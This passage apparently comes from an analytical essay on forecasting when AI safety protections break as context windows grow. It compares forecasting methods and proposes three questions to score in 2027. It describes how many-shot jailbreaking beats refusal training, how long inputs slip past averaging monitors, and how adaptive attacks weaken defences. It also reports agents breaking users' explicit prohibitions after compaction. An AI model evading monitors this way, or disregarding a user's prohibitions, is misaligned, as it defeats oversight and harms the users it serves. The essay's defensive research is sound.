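| Number of examples | Refusal training against many-shot attacks | Power law | Slope over short attacks |
| The model's own competence | General-purpose monitors; standing instructions | None without testing | Curve for that model |
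| Reading time | Human audit | Hours rise in proportion to length | Reading speed |

Kramár and colleagues' results allow a partial test of this approach because they tried 16 classifiers, both probes and general-purpose models. On short inputs, all 16 missed at most 20% of attacks and flagged at most 5% of ordinary harmless inputs, but eight exceeded at least one of these limits on long inputs.

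The classification explains seven of the eight failures. Two probes that averaged over the whole input and were trained only on short text missed most long attacks. The five classifiers that raised too many false alarms all took a maximum. Flash Lite, the eighth failure, had the same design as Flash, so only a test could have revealed the problem.

The classification also wrongly predicted that several protections would fail. An averaging design passed after training on long inputs, as did several probes that took a maximum more carefully. Sorting protections by design shows which kind of error to look for, but not whether the error will be large enough to matter.

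### Published forecasts and how they fared

Published forecasts on this subject are mostly about the size of context windows. In Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (December 2025), Kai Williams gave an 80% chance that the windows of leading models would stay around a million tokens through 2026. Williams reasoned that larger windows run into limits of the standard model architecture, and that smaller ones are cheaper and just as good for most tasks.

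With less than a month left, the forecast looks right. Even Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released on 18 November, has a context window of about a million tokens, according to AI Toolbox.

An older forecast is harder to score. In October 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will a large language model with a context window* (2023), about when a model with a window of at least 5 million tokens would be "freely accessible to anyone". In February 2025, the median forecast was 6 April 2025. Meta released Llama 4 Scout, with an advertised window of 10 million tokens, on 5 April.

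The one-day gap owes a lot to luck, because the median came from only ten forecasters, who put half their probability outside the two years from July 2024 to June 2026. The question was also still open on Metaculus in October 2025, with an estimate of January 2026, possibly because of its wording. Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, noted that the companies hosting Scout at launch limited it to 128,000 or 328,000 tokens, so whether the event happened depends on whether an advertised window counts.

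A third forecast had the opposite problem, because there was little left to forecast for most of the period. According to Accrue, a prediction market on whether models' context windows would exceed 500,000 tokens by the end of 2025 had 13 traders and stood at 98% when it resolved. Google had previewed a window twice that size in February 2024.

Forecasts about security tend to be too broad to help an operator. In the same Understanding AI article, Steve Newman gave a 90% chance that AI would not play a crucial part in any unusually large catastrophe in 2026. Neither outcome would show which protection had held or failed.

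These are very few forecasts from which to judge anyone's skill. By comparison, Open Philanthropy (2023) had 69 resolved questions when it examined Metaculus forecasts on AI progress in general. An operator who wants a crowd forecast of a break point will probably have to commission one.

### A backtest from March 2024

Another way to compare the methods is to ask what each could have predicted at a past date. The table does this for 1 March 2024. By then, Google had previewed a million-token window and Wolf and colleagues' theorem on refusals had been public for almost a year, but Anthropic had not yet published its work on many-shot jailbreaking.

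| Method | Forecast on 1 March 2024 | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend in window size | Windows pass 150 million tokens by February 2025 | The longest in Epoch AI's data at that date was 2 million |
| No change in window size | Leading windows stay near 1 million | Correct for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, within a factor of about two |
| Theorem on refusals | A long enough prompt defeats refusal training | Anthropic published many-shot jailbreaking a month later |
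| Classification by design | Averaging monitors miss more; summaries lose rules; label checks hold | Experiments in 2025 and 2026 found all three |
| Curve fitting | Little or no public data to fit | Chen and colleagues published guardrail curves in August 2026 |
| Crowd forecast | A date for 5-million-token windows, nothing on protections | Scout advertised 10 million in April 2025 |

Extrapolating the trend in window length gave the worst forecast. The longest window had grown from 32,000 to a million tokens in eight months, a rate of more than 150-fold a year. Even at the 30-fold annual rate that Epoch AI later estimated, the forecast for February 2025 would have been 30 million tokens, 15 times too high. Assuming no change would have been far more accurate about window length, but it might have led an operator to conclude that protections were safe. Protections still failed in long conversations,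 after compaction, and when padding filled only part of the window.

The theorem gave neither a date nor a practical length. Classification did best but deserves the least credit, because someone who already knows about compaction and averaging probes can easily sort them into the right rows. A forecaster in 2024 might not have put compaction on the list. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that retrospective tests are error-prone and often leak information about the outcome, and this test is exposed to that problem. Classification also predicts that almost every protection that reads text will weaken, so some of its predictions were bound to be right, but it could not have shown which protection would fail first.

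### How far to trust these methods

Context windows have grown sharply only a handful of times, too few to support a statistical rule about what fails after each increase. Forecasters can learn more from the many measurements within each study, such as LongGuard's tests of each guardrail at eight lengths. These measurements are not fully independent, though, because several of the guardrails belong to the same model families and all were tested on the same samples.

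Publication bias makes failures look more common than they are, because a defence that works at a million tokens is less likely to become a paper. The best correction is to use studies that report every design tested. In the Gemini tests, half of the classifiers remained effective, while no guardrail in LongGuard met a 70% recall standard at 32,768 words. Some of the Gemini classifiers were built for long inputs, which helps to explain the difference and means that neither figure is a neutral base rate.

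Most of the guardrails in LongGuard have between 4 and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A leading model might do far better as a monitor, so their curves may not hold for leading models. The curves are still useful because operators use small models as monitors to save money, and those operators should expect similar results.

Models also improve, so a measured curve goes out of date. The average guardrail's break point would have to rise about 1,500-fold for the guardrail to reach 70% recall at 750,000 words. The effective length of the best models rose about 128-fold between September 2024 and June 2025, and at that pace a 1,500-fold gain would take 14 months. There is no evidence that guardrails are improving that quickly, but an operator can check by repeating the same test on each new version. Better models can also weaken a protection, as happened when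 larger models learned faster from many-shot examples.

Attackers are the hardest problem, because they look for whatever the test left out. Phan and colleagues' defence, for example, stopped almost every ordinary attack at both lengths but weakened as the context grew against an attack designed to beat it. A test with fixed attacks therefore gives an optimistic break point. Testers can reduce this bias by letting an attacker adapt at every length with the same budget. Jones and colleagues also suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use and updating the forecast as that probability changes. This could reveal a new attack that is getting close to working, but not one that works the first time.

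### Three questions to score by the end of 2027

Forecasts recorded in advance avoid the hindsight bias of a backtest. Each of these questions closes on 31 December 2027 and resolves "no" unless public evidence available by then supports a "yes".

1. **Will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI offer a model that accepts more than 2 million input tokens in one request?** The company's own documentation must list the limit, and any paying developer must be able to use all of it without special approval. Previews and research announcements do not count. These conditions avoid the dispute over Scout. Williams's 80% forecast for 2026 suggests starting at around 20% for "yes". Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* identifies cost and speed as the main obstacles to much longer contexts, so a sharp fall in the cost of long inputs would be a reason to go higher.

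2. **Will a guardrail catch at least 80% of harmful samples and flag at most 10% of harmless ones at 32,768 words on LongGuard's main test?** The guardrail must read each input whole, without splitting it, and an unreadable verdict counts as an error. The published result must cover all five positions. The best recall so far is GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's 69%, with 20% of harmless inputs flagged. Chen and colleagues have released their code and data, so anyone can run the test.

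3. **Will an experiment find that an agent product from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI breaks a user's explicit prohibition in at least 10% of sessions after compaction, and in at most 1% of matched sessions with the full history?** The product must use a model released in 2027 and its default compaction settings, and the experiment must include at least 100 sessions of each kind. In *Governance Decay*, Chen found rates of 30% and 0% across seven models, but with unusually short summaries. A "no" could mean that the products had improved or that nobody ran the experiment, so forecasters should estimate the chance of each separately.
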